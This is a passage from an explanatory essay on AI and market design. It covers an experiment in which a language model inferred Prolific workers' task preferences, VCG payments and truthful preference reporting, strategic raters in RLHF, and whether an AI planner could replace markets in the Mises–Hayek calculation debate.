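Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could make more market designs practical by making it easier to find out what people want, though they leave open whether people would be better off overall. Three of the same researchers, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), tested part of this idea in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* with 781 workers from Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks, often surveys. The workers first described the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. They then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which differed in length, pay and subject and started in a random order.

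Most workers left their lists largely unsorted. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered items takes about 39 moves, even if no move is wasted, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. They usually moved their favourites to the top, sometimes moved a few dislikes to the bottom, and left much of the middle where it was. Teams of MBA students who ranked 31 company projects also left their lists partly unsorted, even though the ranking determined what they would work on all semester.

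A mechanism that takes such a list at face value will treat a random order as a preference. The descriptions contained information that the lists did not. One worker had no microphone set up, and another avoided anything about animals after a distressing task. Both facts would apply to new tasks as well as the 50 on the list.

Rusak and colleagues had a language model use the standard gamble to turn each worker's description into utilities. The best task in each gamble came from the worker's own ranking, and the model inferred the worst from her description, so the utilities depended on both the ranking and the description.

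The order of these utilities agreed with the workers' rankings much better than chance, and the agreement was closer for workers who had moved more tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that careless rankings make the model look worse than it is. That is plausible, but workers who rank carefully probably also write better descriptions, which could also explain the closer agreement.

The researchers then simulated markets of 50 workers, each of whom could get only one task. They placed every worker in a congested market, with the 49 people whose rankings were most like hers, and in an uncongested one, with the 49 whose rankings were least like hers. In each market, they used three methods to assign tasks:

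- Workers picked in a random order, according to their own rankings.
- The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism assigned tasks using the utilities from the language model.
- Each worker applied for one task, which she had chosen knowing that others might want it too, and a draw decided between rival applicants.

Two days later, 704 of the workers came back. Each saw the tasks that the three methods had assigned her in one of her two markets, without knowing which method had assigned which task, and picked the one she liked best. Some workers saw only two tasks, because two methods had assigned the same task or the worker's application had failed.

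In the uncongested markets, about 45% of workers picked the task they had applied for, about 35% picked the one that came from random picking with their own rankings, and the fewest picked the Hylland–Zeckhauser task. In the congested markets, the share for applications fell to about 30% and the Hylland–Zeckhauser share rose substantially, but workers most often picked the task from random picking. The model's matches therefore became more popular as congestion rose but did not overtake the matches from people's own rankings, although Rusak and colleagues describe the result as showing that people prefer the model's matches under heavy congestion.

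It is also unclear why they became more popular. The researchers only paired the model's utilities with Hylland–Zeckhauser and people's own rankings with random picking, so the source of the preferences and the mechanism changed together. Hylland–Zeckhauser may have done well despite poor utilities, or good utilities may have made up for some other weakness. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also need to test random picking with the model's rankings and Hylland–Zeckhauser with utilities that people supplied themselves.

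Simulations can't settle how much people must communicate to get a good allocation. Hylland–Zeckhauser did much better than random picking in congested markets when measured by the model's utilities, but it had used those same utilities to assign the tasks. The researchers report that it also did better when they judged the results by people's own rankings, but it didn't come first when judged by the workers' choices two days later.

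Those choices could also have missed its main benefit. Suppose the same test showed each of the three workers their shift from random picking next to their shift from Hylland–Zeckhauser. Ana always gets the evening from Hylland–Zeckhauser. Random picking gives her a better shift a third of the time, a worse one a third of the time and the same one otherwise. Ben and Cleo would also prefer each method's result a third of the time. The test would end in a tie, although Ana's expected utility is 0.9 under Hylland–Zeckhauser and 0.63 under random picking. It counts only which result people prefer, while the advantage of Hylland–Zeckhauser comes from how strongly they prefer it. Asking people how much they would pay to switch, or letting them choose between the lotteries before the draw, would be a fairer test.

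The workers' sorting habits suggest that people are willing to put their ten or so favourites in order, so an allocator could ask for those and let a model order the remaining tasks from the description. Rusak and colleagues expect a model to help most with these middling options, but their experiment seldom tested that, because even in the congested markets, 67% of the workers had a task from their own top ten among the options they saw.

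## Will people report their preferences truthfully?

So far we have mostly assumed that people answer an allocator's questions honestly. But if Ana, Ben and Cleo know that their answers will decide who gets which shift, some of them may do better by lying.

Suppose the manager asks for everyone's utilities and picks the roster with the highest total. All three value the morning at 1 and the night at 0, while the evening is worth 0.9 to Ana, 0.2 to Ben and 0.5 to Cleo. If they are honest, Ana gets the evening and a coin toss decides whether Ben or Cleo gets the morning, for a total of 1.9. But if Ben says the morning is worth 1.1 to him, giving it to him raises the reported total to 2.0, so he is certain to get it. He loses nothing by lying. Cleo can answer with 1.2 and Ben with 1.3, and soon the manager can't tell from their numbers who wants the morning more.

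Scoring everybody's best shift 1 and worst shift 0 would prevent this lie, but not others. Suppose Cleo really valued the evening at 0.6. If she is honest, she gets a 50% chance of the morning, which is worth 0.5 to her. If she claims that the evening is worth 0.95, she takes it from Ana and gets 0.6 for certain. Ana and Ben then toss a coin for the morning, and the total of everyone's true values falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

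### Charging people for what they cost others

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a solution between 1961 and 1973. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, the manager still picks the roster with the highest reported total, but each worker pays according to how much her presence lowers the others' total. Her payment is the best total the others could have had without her, minus the total they get with her.

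Let's treat the utilities as money and suppose that Ben wins the coin toss. Without him, Cleo would get the morning and Ana the evening, for a total of 1.9. With him, Ana gets the evening and Cleo the night, so their total is 0.9. Without Ana, Ben would get the morning and Cleo the evening, for a total of 1.5. With her, Ben and Cleo's total is 1.0.

| | Others' total without her or him | Others' total with her or him | Payment | Value of own shift | Net gain |
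|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben breaks even, as he would have if he had lost the toss. If he says the morning is worth 1.1, he gets it for certain but still pays 1.0, so he gains nothing. If it were really worth only 0.8 to him, the same lie would lose him 0.2.

The general reason is that

Ana's net gain = her value + others' total with her − others' total without her.

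Ana can't influence the last term, so she does best under the roster that maximises the sum of the first two. The manager will pick that roster if she tells the truth.

In effect, the other workers' reports set a menu for Ana on which the morning costs 1.0, the evening 0.5 and the night nothing. Her own report only determines which item she gets. Wojtowicz and colleagues, building on earlier work on voting, show that strategy-proof ways of training an AI system have the same structure. Each person faces a menu she can't change, and the rule gives her the item she likes best.

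### The revelation principle

In an earlier example, each worker named one shift, and Ana named evenings because she expected Ben and Cleo to name mornings. The manager could have spared her the calculation by asking for her utilities and naming the best shift on her behalf. If he did this for everybody, Ana would have no reason to lie, because a lie would make him choose as if she had different tastes.

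If a mechanism achieves some outcome when everybody plays their best strategy, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking people for their preferences and giving them no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. Economists can therefore find out which outcomes are possible by studying only mechanisms under which honesty is a best strategy.

The principle assumes that people know their preferences and can report them without effort. But somebody who has never worked a split shift may not know how much they would mind one, and nobody could easily value a billion bundles. People also have to realise that honesty is in their interest. In laboratory experiments and real admissions systems, many participants misreport their preferences even though they cannot gain by it under the rules.

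### Drawbacks of the payments

In the shift example, the manager collects 1.5 and the workers keep only 0.4 of the 1.9 their shifts are worth. If the workers had picked in random order and paid nothing, their expected total would have been 1.53, and each would have been better off.

Sharing the 1.5 equally would leave Ana with 0.9 and the others with 0.5 each, but it would give people a reason to lie again. If Cleo said the evening was worth 0.8 to her, Ana would still get it, but Ana's payment would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and Cleo's refund would rise by 0.1.

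Workers can also collude. Ben could offer Cleo 0.4 to say that no shift is worth anything to her. He would then get the morning for a payment of only 0.1, because his presence would seem to leave the others almost no worse off. Even without collusion, the payments favour people who can easily afford them. To calculate the payments, the allocator must also find the best allocation for the whole group and again with each person left out, which can be very hard when people want bundles.

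Many allocators can't charge, for example when they assign school places or donor organs. They can let people pick in random order. This is strategy-proof because each person takes the best option left, but it ignores how strong people's preferences are. Allocators can also give people budgets of pretend money, which leaves little scope for manipulation in a large market. When the same people face many similar decisions, an allocator can ration strong claims, for instance by letting each worker mark one week in four as important. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that this kind of rationing can recover nearly all the lost value as the number of decisions grows.

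### Choices can mislead too

People can be strategic in what they choose as well as in what they say, so the manager can't rule out strategic behavior by watching what people do instead of asking them.

Suppose a shopper values a monthly delivery at $10, and the seller first charges $8. If she buys, the seller learns that she values it highly and charges $9 the next month, so she gains $2 and then $1. If she refuses, the seller concludes that she values it less and charges $4 the next month, so she gains $6. She therefore refuses a delivery that is worth more to her than its price. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) proves that when a seller can't commit to future prices, the effect can eliminate everything the seller would gain by adjusting prices to buyers' past behaviour.

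People also act strategically when they want an algorithm to understand them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Nearly half said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones, so a program that assumed their behaviour reflected their tastes would have got those tastes wrong.

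In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) offered people a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. Participants knew that a statistical model would set each person's price for the ticket from their answers to a survey. When the survey asked about risk, answers to seven of the ten questions differed from those of people with nothing at stake, which lowered the prices the model set. When the survey asked about film genres, answers to only two of the ten questions differed, and prices didn't fall.

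An allocator could therefore reduce manipulation by using data whose relevance people can't see, but this works partly because people don't know how to protect themselves. People in the film group were also less likely to pay to hide their answers, and more often failed to hide them when doing so would have saved money.

Some people also respond to how a seller treats others. In *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (2024), 40% of buyers left a store at a cost to themselves after learning that it offered some customers lower prices. Someone who saw only the store's sales might have thought these buyers had lost interest in the product.

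Choices are more trustworthy than words when a misleading choice would leave the chooser worse off and nobody will use it against her. Ana's shift swaps may meet both conditions until she learns that the manager uses them to plan next month's roster. After that, she may start swapping out of evenings she doesn't mind.

### Combining comparisons with payments

VCG payments normally require people to state what each option is worth in money, which many find hard. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons between pairs of options instead. Its example is an electricity grid that sometimes needs households to use less heating or cooling. A household may not know the dollar cost of a colder bedroom, but it can say which of two adjustments it prefers. The program estimates each household's costs from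 its own answers, finds the cheapest way to meet the grid's needs, and pays each household what its flexibility saves the others.

The method assumes that a household's burden is a weighted sum of known features, such as the adjustment in each room, and that honest answers follow the noisy-choice formula. Under these assumptions, Landolt and colleagues prove that three quantities stay below a limit with high probability: what anyone can gain by lying, what an honest household can lose by taking part, and the average extra burden per household compared with the best allocation. Halving this limit takes about four times as many questions. If the program makes many allocations and keeps asking questions in between, the average loss per round approaches zero.

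In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per household, a household that overstated its costs gained up to $0.22 when the operator paid each household its estimated costs, and at most $0.03 with VCG payments. But few real households would answer 1,000 questions, and the researchers didn't test the method on people.

The main results also depend on knowing how consistently each person chooses. As we saw earlier, choices between shifts look the same whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones. Landolt and colleagues suggest using money to separate the two. If Ana chooses between the same shift with and without an extra $5, her taste in shifts doesn't matter, so the share of times she picks the lower pay shows how often she makes mistakes. But this comparison is easy, and if Ana is more careful with it than when she weighs evenings against nights, the program's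 estimate of how strong her preferences are will be wrong.

### Finding out what a new shift is worth

An honest report can still be inaccurate if people don't know what an option is worth to them. Economists often measure that value with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A person names the most she would pay, a computer draws a random price, and she buys at that price if it's no higher than the amount she named. Lying can only make her miss a good deal or accept a bad one. But the procedure gives her little reason to learn more about what the option is worth to her if that takes effort.

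*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) gives an example of how badly this can go, which we adapt here to shifts. Suppose a new split shift would be worth 1 to half the workers and 0 to the rest. Trying it would cost more than 1, so nobody does. Workers can learn from a free quiz whether the shift would suit them, but there is a 50% chance that the quiz is broken and gives everyone a yes.

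A worker who gets a yes has a two-thirds chance of liking the shift, so she honestly reports 2/3. If the quiz is broken, everybody reports 2/3. If it works, half report 2/3 and half report 0, so the average report is 1/3. The true average is 1/2 either way, so a manager who knew these odds would do better to guess 1/2 without asking anyone.

In Camara and colleagues' solution, each worker predicts the average of the others' reports before reporting her own value, and earns more the closer her prediction is. Suppose Ana gets a yes, tries the shift anyway and hates it. She now knows that the quiz is broken and that colleagues who relied on it will report 2/3. If the reward is large enough, it is worth trying the shift to learn this. People have a reason to keep learning as long as their errors have the same source. Once their errors are unrelated, they cancel out in the average.

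With enough people and large enough rewards, the average report can match the true average. But people may settle into a pattern in which few investigate. The method then guarantees only an estimate as good as that of somebody who knew the odds and asked nobody. Camara and colleagues set no limit on the rewards and leave tests on real people to later work.

They also prove that no mechanism can offer even this minimum guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. The average also doesn't show which workers would like the split shift, and the manager needs to know that to assign shifts. A trial week might be cheaper than a large prize, and she would learn about each worker individually.

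Auctions have a similar problem when bidders have to research what they are buying. In *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025), the seller must give bidders a reason to do the research, as well as to take part and honestly report what they find.

### Raters who want to steer a language model

People who rate a language model's answers may care how the model turns out. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can exploit a method that estimates each person's preferences and maximises the total.

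In a version of their example, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about sources. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 3/4, so the model learns to give A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity. A then seems worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 1/2, below B's 3/4, and the model learns to give B. She gains 1/4 and the other rater loses 1/2. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of the trained model.

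Making the training strategy-proof can also lead to worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that when people must share one outcome, a strategy-proof voting rule either always follows the same person or only chooses between the same two options. Picking shifts in random order avoids this problem because each worker cares only about her own shift, but everyone who uses a language model gets the same model.

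One way to encourage truthful ratings is to pay raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt VCG payments to the training of language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and use medians instead. If three raters give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims 900. They prove that raters then gain almost nothing by lying, and that the total benefit to raters is close to the best possible when there are many raters and ratings. But the proof assumes that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, and the median has to be close to the average. In this example the average is 4, so the median gives too little weight to the person who cares most.

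Ordinary training pools everyone's comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this pooling can work like a Borda count, which can give raters a reason to lie here too. In the earlier example, B beat A by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 raters preferred A. If 21 of those 60 had pretended to like B least, A would have won by 120 to 119.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a case where this incentive disappears. If raters never make mistakes and the model faces the same mix of questions as in training, pooled training has the same average effect as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. A rater who lies about one comparison then makes the answer she likes less more likely on that question and gains nothing on the others. Real raters do make mistakes, though, and training the model to favour the highest-scoring answers also departs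 from this case.

Following a random rater also ignores strength of preference, so the loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely about something and most lean slightly the other way. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rule to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, it lost only a limited share of the best possible total.

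Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues measured how often raters lie. A rater paid by the hour to compare answers probably has little to gain from lying, but a company that wants a model to recommend its products could have a strong incentive to give misleading ratings.

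## Could an AI planner that asked everyone do without markets?

Suppose an AI system could interview everyone in a country each week, get honest answers and work out a plan from them. It would tell factories what to make and people what they would receive, and nobody would need to buy or sell anything. Economists debated whether planners could do this long before computers were available, and advances in AI have revived the debate.

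### The calculation debate

Ludwig von Mises started this debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. In the economy he described, people buy and sell consumer goods, but nobody trades factories, machines or mines because the state owns them all. In a passage reprinted in *The Mises Reader*, he granted that planners might know exactly which goods people need most urgently, but he thought they still couldn't tell how best to produce them. A new railway, for example, would make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal and labour that could make other things. In a market, somebody can add up these costs in money. Mises argued that without prices for iron and labour, planners could only guess.

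Planners would need to know more than people's preferences. Suppose a country has 90 units of steel and 90 units of labour, and makes only bicycles and stoves.

| | Value to consumers | Steel needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $50 | 1 | 2 |
| Stove | $40 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan is to make 30 bicycles and 30 stoves, worth $2,700. With three more units of steel, the country could make 29 bicycles and 32 stoves, worth $30 more in total, so a unit of steel is worth $10. Three more units of labour would add $60, so a unit of labour is worth $20. A railway that needs 30 units of each therefore costs 30 × $10 + 30 × $20, or $900. The remaining steel and labour would make only 20 bicycles and 20 stoves, worth $1,800, which is $900 less than the best plan without the railway.

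Economists call these values shadow prices, and nobody had to trade any steel to find them. Mises accepted that planners could value a machine by working out what they would lose without it, but denied that they could express that value as a money price. The example suggests he was wrong, as long as the planners know every number in the table. But asking consumers what they want gives the planners only the first column, and they have to get the rest from producers.

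The economist Oskar Lange replied to the sceptics in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would start with any prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. A program can find prices for shifts in the same way. In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) wrote that a computer could solve the whole problem in less than a second, and that the market was a computing device from before the age of electronics. But he did not propose to abolish shops. He thought planners could use computers to forecast what people would buy, but would have to check the forecasts against actual purchases.

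Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody could gather all the facts a central planner would need. These facts are scattered among many people, such as who has a machine standing idle this week or which ships are leaving half empty. Officials who turn them into statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, which loses details that matter. Prices let people act on these facts without anyone having to collect them. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

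Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices to compare one use of tin with another. Nisan and Segal's theorem about supporting prices leads to a similar conclusion. An AI planner might therefore do without buying and selling, but it would still use prices.

Hayek was writing mostly about production. When people apply his argument to what consumers want, they often combine three different claims. Preferences may be *scattered* among millions of people, which makes them hard to collect. They may be *tacit*, so that people can show them by choosing but can't put them into words. Or they may be *unformed* until people face real options and prices.

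### Scattered preferences

If the only difficulty is that preferences are scattered across many people, AI could change a great deal. A planner could use a language model to interview millions of people at once without reducing Ana's note about her shifts to a tick in a box, which weakens Hayek's point about statistics. The model can also guess much of what people leave unsaid, as the proxies did in Huang and colleagues' simulated auctions.

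Asking still takes up people's time. Ten minutes a week from each of 100 million adults adds up to about 17 million hours, the working week of more than 400,000 people. But shopping probably takes more time than that.

Hayek stressed that economic problems come from change, so a planner couldn't ask everyone once and then follow the same plan for five years. It would have to notice when Ana's children changed schools. It would also have to give her a reason to answer honestly, since her answers would decide what she got. Markets have both problems too, since shops have to keep up with changing tastes and buyers hide how much they would pay. Nisan and Segal's limits on communication also apply to markets.

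Whether a planner with good information would do better than a market is a separate question. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a simulation of 150 industries that scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption. Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with more protection against shortages. The planner also did better in five further economies, and an automated search for conditions under which it would do worse found none.

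However, the simulation favours the planner in several ways, most of which Fernández Salguero points out:

- It assigns 140 firms to industries at random and lets none of them move. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries have no firm at all.
- The planner knows how much of each input every industry needs and what every industry can produce. It also receives a summary of local conditions, which is the information that Hayek said planners couldn't get.
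- The planner has a rule that protects essential goods, and the markets don't.
- The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero instead of working them out.
- It counts everything the planner produces as available to consumers, as if people could take home the steel that went into their bicycles.

The title also mentions polycentric planning, meaning decisions by many partly independent bodies, but the simulation doesn't include such a system. It also doesn't test asking people what they want, because a formula generates demand and the planner receives a copy with an average error of about 3%. The simulation does support Lange on one point. The arithmetic is no longer an obstacle, since a computer solved the production equations for 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second.

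### Tacit preferences

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek said that people couldn't list all their useful skills for a government agency. They discover how to use many of them only when they learn from the market what others want. Tastes can also be hard to put into words, and AI could help with this to some extent, because a program can learn tastes from examples.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed argument that AI will help central decision-makers. They model a firm, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers, and ask who should own the cafés. Ownership matters because people put more effort into a business when they have a stronger claim on its earnings.

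Take the value of a manager's extra effort as 1 when she and headquarters run her café together. If headquarters coordinates both cafés, the value rises to λ. If she runs hers alone, it falls to α. The model divides profits according to what each person would add to every possible team, which gives the manager's work with headquarters a weight of 1/6 and her work alone a weight of 1/2. Part of her incentive is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Since headquarters also works at least as hard when it is the owner, central ownership is better whenever

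λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager can achieve only a fifth as much alone, for instance, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also prove that it is better for the manager to own the café if only she knows what the neighbourhood likes and she can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then can't use the café without her, and owning it gives her more reason to learn about her customers. If AI makes her knowledge transferable, the first condition applies again.

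A further result concerns how much headquarters can handle. With *N* cafés, of which it can coordinate only *K*, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at a fifth, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. AI therefore favours centralization both by making local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it, especially where decisions depend heavily on one another. The trend predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

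Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, and that a franchise manual often spells out the local manager's job. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters transferable, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but expect coordination to favour the centre where decisions are closely connected. The outcome also depends on how widely people can use powerful AI. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

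That doubt seems right, particularly about preferences. The model covers managers' knowledge and effort, but not how anyone finds out what customers want. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that a shopkeeper might once have known best about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, whereas Walmart's headquarters can now see it in the sales data. But the sales data show her loyalty only because she could have bought another flavour or kept her money. A planner that learned from Walmart's records and then closed the shops would get no new records of such choices.

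In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar distinction between eliciting information and aggregating it. They grant that computers can combine far more information than any human planner could, but they doubt that AI can replace markets in eliciting it. Markets do this by letting people choose among many products at various prices. Their objection doesn't depend on AI being unintelligent, so better models alone won't resolve it.

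Planners can also offer people choices at prices. Wharton does this for course places, and American food banks have bid for donated food in a currency of their own. An AI planner could do the same for many goods, and could probably learn people's preferences from fewer choices than a shop needs. It would then be keeping a market for consumers, as Lange's board did, while planning production itself.

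Goldstein and Salib add that even a planner with enough information might have no advantage over a market. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an allocation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so a planner couldn't make everyone better off. But a fully informed planner could reach that allocation under the same conditions, so this result doesn't favour either system. Much depends on how well each handles monopoly, pollution and inequality, which the ideal conditions exclude or ignore. Goldstein and Salib accept that market failure is the crucial question, and expect democratic governments to correct it.

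### Is the problem knowledge or property?

Some followers of Mises think this focus on knowledge is mistaken. In a reply published by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous responds to a Financial Times claim that an AI with everyone's data would "bury Hayek". He argues that planners lack property rights, and that more knowledge can't make up for this. He says nobody can calculate a real profit or loss on capital that nobody owns, because nobody gains when the plan is right or loses when it is wrong. In his view, this is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in tiny Estonia.

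One argument is that without owners there are no meaningful costs to calculate. The bicycle example counts against this, since the cost of the railway is the bicycles and stoves that people go without, whoever owns the steel. A more convincing argument is that people take more care over figures when mistakes would lose them money. This is also partly an argument about knowledge, because in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model a manager who owns her café has more reason to find out what the neighbourhood likes.

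But incentives other than ownership can also make people careful. Managers of large companies usually decide what to do with other people's capital, and their employers use bonuses and the threat of dismissal to encourage good decisions. A planner could reward accurate reports in a similar way, although ownership may still work better for long-term investments whose results take decades to appear. The argument also has little bearing on consumers' preferences, since Ana knows how she feels about evening shifts whether or not anybody owns the factory.

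The answer depends a good deal on how much of the economy the planner runs. Mises accepted that a state-owned business can calculate when it operates inside a market economy, because it can use outside prices and copy private firms. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, says the same of planning within companies. An AI system that assigns hospital beds or school places can look up what a nurse or a building costs, but one that ran the whole economy would have to work out those costs itself.

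### Unformed preferences

The most radical of the three claims is that preferences don't exist until people choose. Buchanan (1982), in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, criticises fellow economists for saying that a planner who knew everyone's utilities could copy the market's result. He argues that people don't have complete sets of utilities before they choose. Economists can use utilities to describe people's choices afterwards, but choosing produces those utilities. People don't know what they will choose before they trade, and Buchanan concludes that no planner could know either, unless people lack free will.

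If he is right, AI changes nothing about the original problem, because no interview or brain scan can find a preference that doesn't exist yet. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because other people can sometimes predict a choice before the person makes it. Ana may not know which of two flats she will take until she has seen both, even though her sister could have told her a week ago. Claude often correctly predicted which lotteries Ellis and Huang's participants would choose, but few people would conclude that the participants lacked free will.

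But the planner's task is harder than predicting one choice. What Ana buys depends on prices, which depend on what everyone else buys, and people's tastes may change as they trade. Small errors about individuals could add up to large errors about the whole economy.

Hayek's 1968 lecture mainly describes competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. If the facts are only unknown, something other than a market might discover them too. The lecture is often read as supporting Buchanan, and Goldstein and Salib cite it for the view that the relevant information may not even exist without markets. Hayek does say that demand curves, which show how much people would buy at each price, result from competition and don't exist beforehand, but his main claim is weaker.

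Davidson relies on what the economist Lynne Kiesling calls emergent knowledge, which exists only while people are acting for a purpose in a particular situation. He infers that AI can't supply it, because AI works in advance and outside the market. That is true of a program that only makes forecasts. But if a program let Ana try a split shift for a week, she would be acting for a purpose in a real situation, and she could learn something that she hadn't known and the program had no data on.

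Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives an example of a preference that asking people failed to reveal. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway, despite objections from the rest of the company, and people bought it. Lange conceded a similar point when he wrote that the television industry had created the demand for television sets.

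### Would simulated or trial choices be enough?

A planner could use a model to predict what people would do if they had a Walkman, but the model would have been trained on data from people who didn't have one, so it might repeat the mistake in the surveys. Peng, Toubia and colleagues' digital twins did poorly at predicting people's answers to new questions. Models will improve, but the only way to check a simulated choice about something new is to let some people make the real choice.

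Trial choices are more promising. If a planner makes a thousand Walkmans and lets people spend part of a limited budget on them, they face real options and prices, as the claim about unformed preferences requires. The planner doesn't need to know beforehand what people will want.

But trials have limits. Nobody can try out major surgery, and an early telephone was of little use until other people had one. A small trial also can't show what prices would be if everybody's tastes had changed. And a planner can't try every product, so it has to choose which ones to test, and a planner that tested only the products its forecasts favoured would have rejected the Walkman.

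Markets deal with this by letting many people risk money on ideas that others think are bad. Hayek warned that discovery would stop if a majority could prevent a few people from experimenting. But Morita succeeded partly because he could overrule his colleagues, so the Walkman isn't clear evidence for decentralised decisions. It mattered more that somebody could act on a hunch that the available evidence contradicted. An AI planner could allow for that by giving thousands of people small budgets to develop whatever they liked. It would still need a rule for deciding who got more money afterwards, and the obvious rule is to give more to those whose products people choose to buy.

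### What makes a market's result good?

If choosing creates preferences, it is harder to say why the market's result is good. Suppose morning shifts are expensive, so Ana buys evening ones, makes friends there and comes to prefer evenings. The market has given her what she wants. But if a planner had assigned her to evenings, she might have made the same friends and formed the same preference, and the planner could have made the same claim. Any system that shapes people's tastes can satisfy some of the tastes it has shaped. Defenders of markets therefore can't say both that preferences arise only through trade and that markets are best because they satisfy preferences, unless they have some other way of comparing the results.

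Buchanan avoids the problem by judging the process instead of the result. He thought a market's result is good because people reached it through voluntary exchange, and that economists should stop treating markets as a means to efficiency. This is consistent, but he can't then argue that a planner would allocate goods less efficiently. It also leaves open what counts as voluntary, which was also a problem for Rothbard's defence of markets.

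Hayek says we should compare markets with what other available methods would achieve, not with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. His test is which system gives a person picked at random the best chance of pursuing her own goals. He admits that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because we would need to know those facts already. He relies instead on history, which he thinks clearly favours societies that use competition.

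By that standard, the record of twentieth-century planning counts heavily against planners, but it doesn't show how well a planner would do with tools no earlier planner had, and somebody would have to try it to find out. Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who is wrong loses her own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system makes a bet it can't undo. This is a good reason to try AI planning first in places that already work without ordinary prices, such as course registration, where people can compare the results and return to the old system.

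### Being given what one would have chosen

Suppose all the practical problems were solved and an AI planner could predict perfectly which shifts Ana would choose. It assigns her those shifts, for the same pay. Has she lost anything by not choosing them herself?

If choosing is valuable only because it leads to good results, a person whose choice the planner predicts perfectly loses nothing by not making it and saves some time. Many of the usual arguments for letting people choose are about results, such as that people know their own circumstances, learn from their mistakes and can refuse a bad offer. Most of these arguments no longer apply if the prediction is perfect.

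Others think choosing matters in itself. When Hayek wrote that nobody had designed an adequate alternative to the price system, he wanted to preserve, among other things, people's freedom to choose their own pursuits. The meaning of some acts also depends on the person having had a choice. The guest who leaves the largest apple for somebody else is being polite, but if the host hands him the medium one, he gets the same apple without having been polite. If Ana gives up a morning so that Ben can take his daughter to school, she has done him a favour. If the planner correctly predicts that she would have done so and gives Ben the morning, he gets the same shift but has no reason to thank her.

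The same is true of larger decisions. Someone who chose to become a nurse can regard her career as her own doing and hold herself responsible for it in a way that someone assigned to nursing by a planner can't, even if both love the work. Experiments on prediction can't test this argument because they measure only whether the result matches what the person would have picked.

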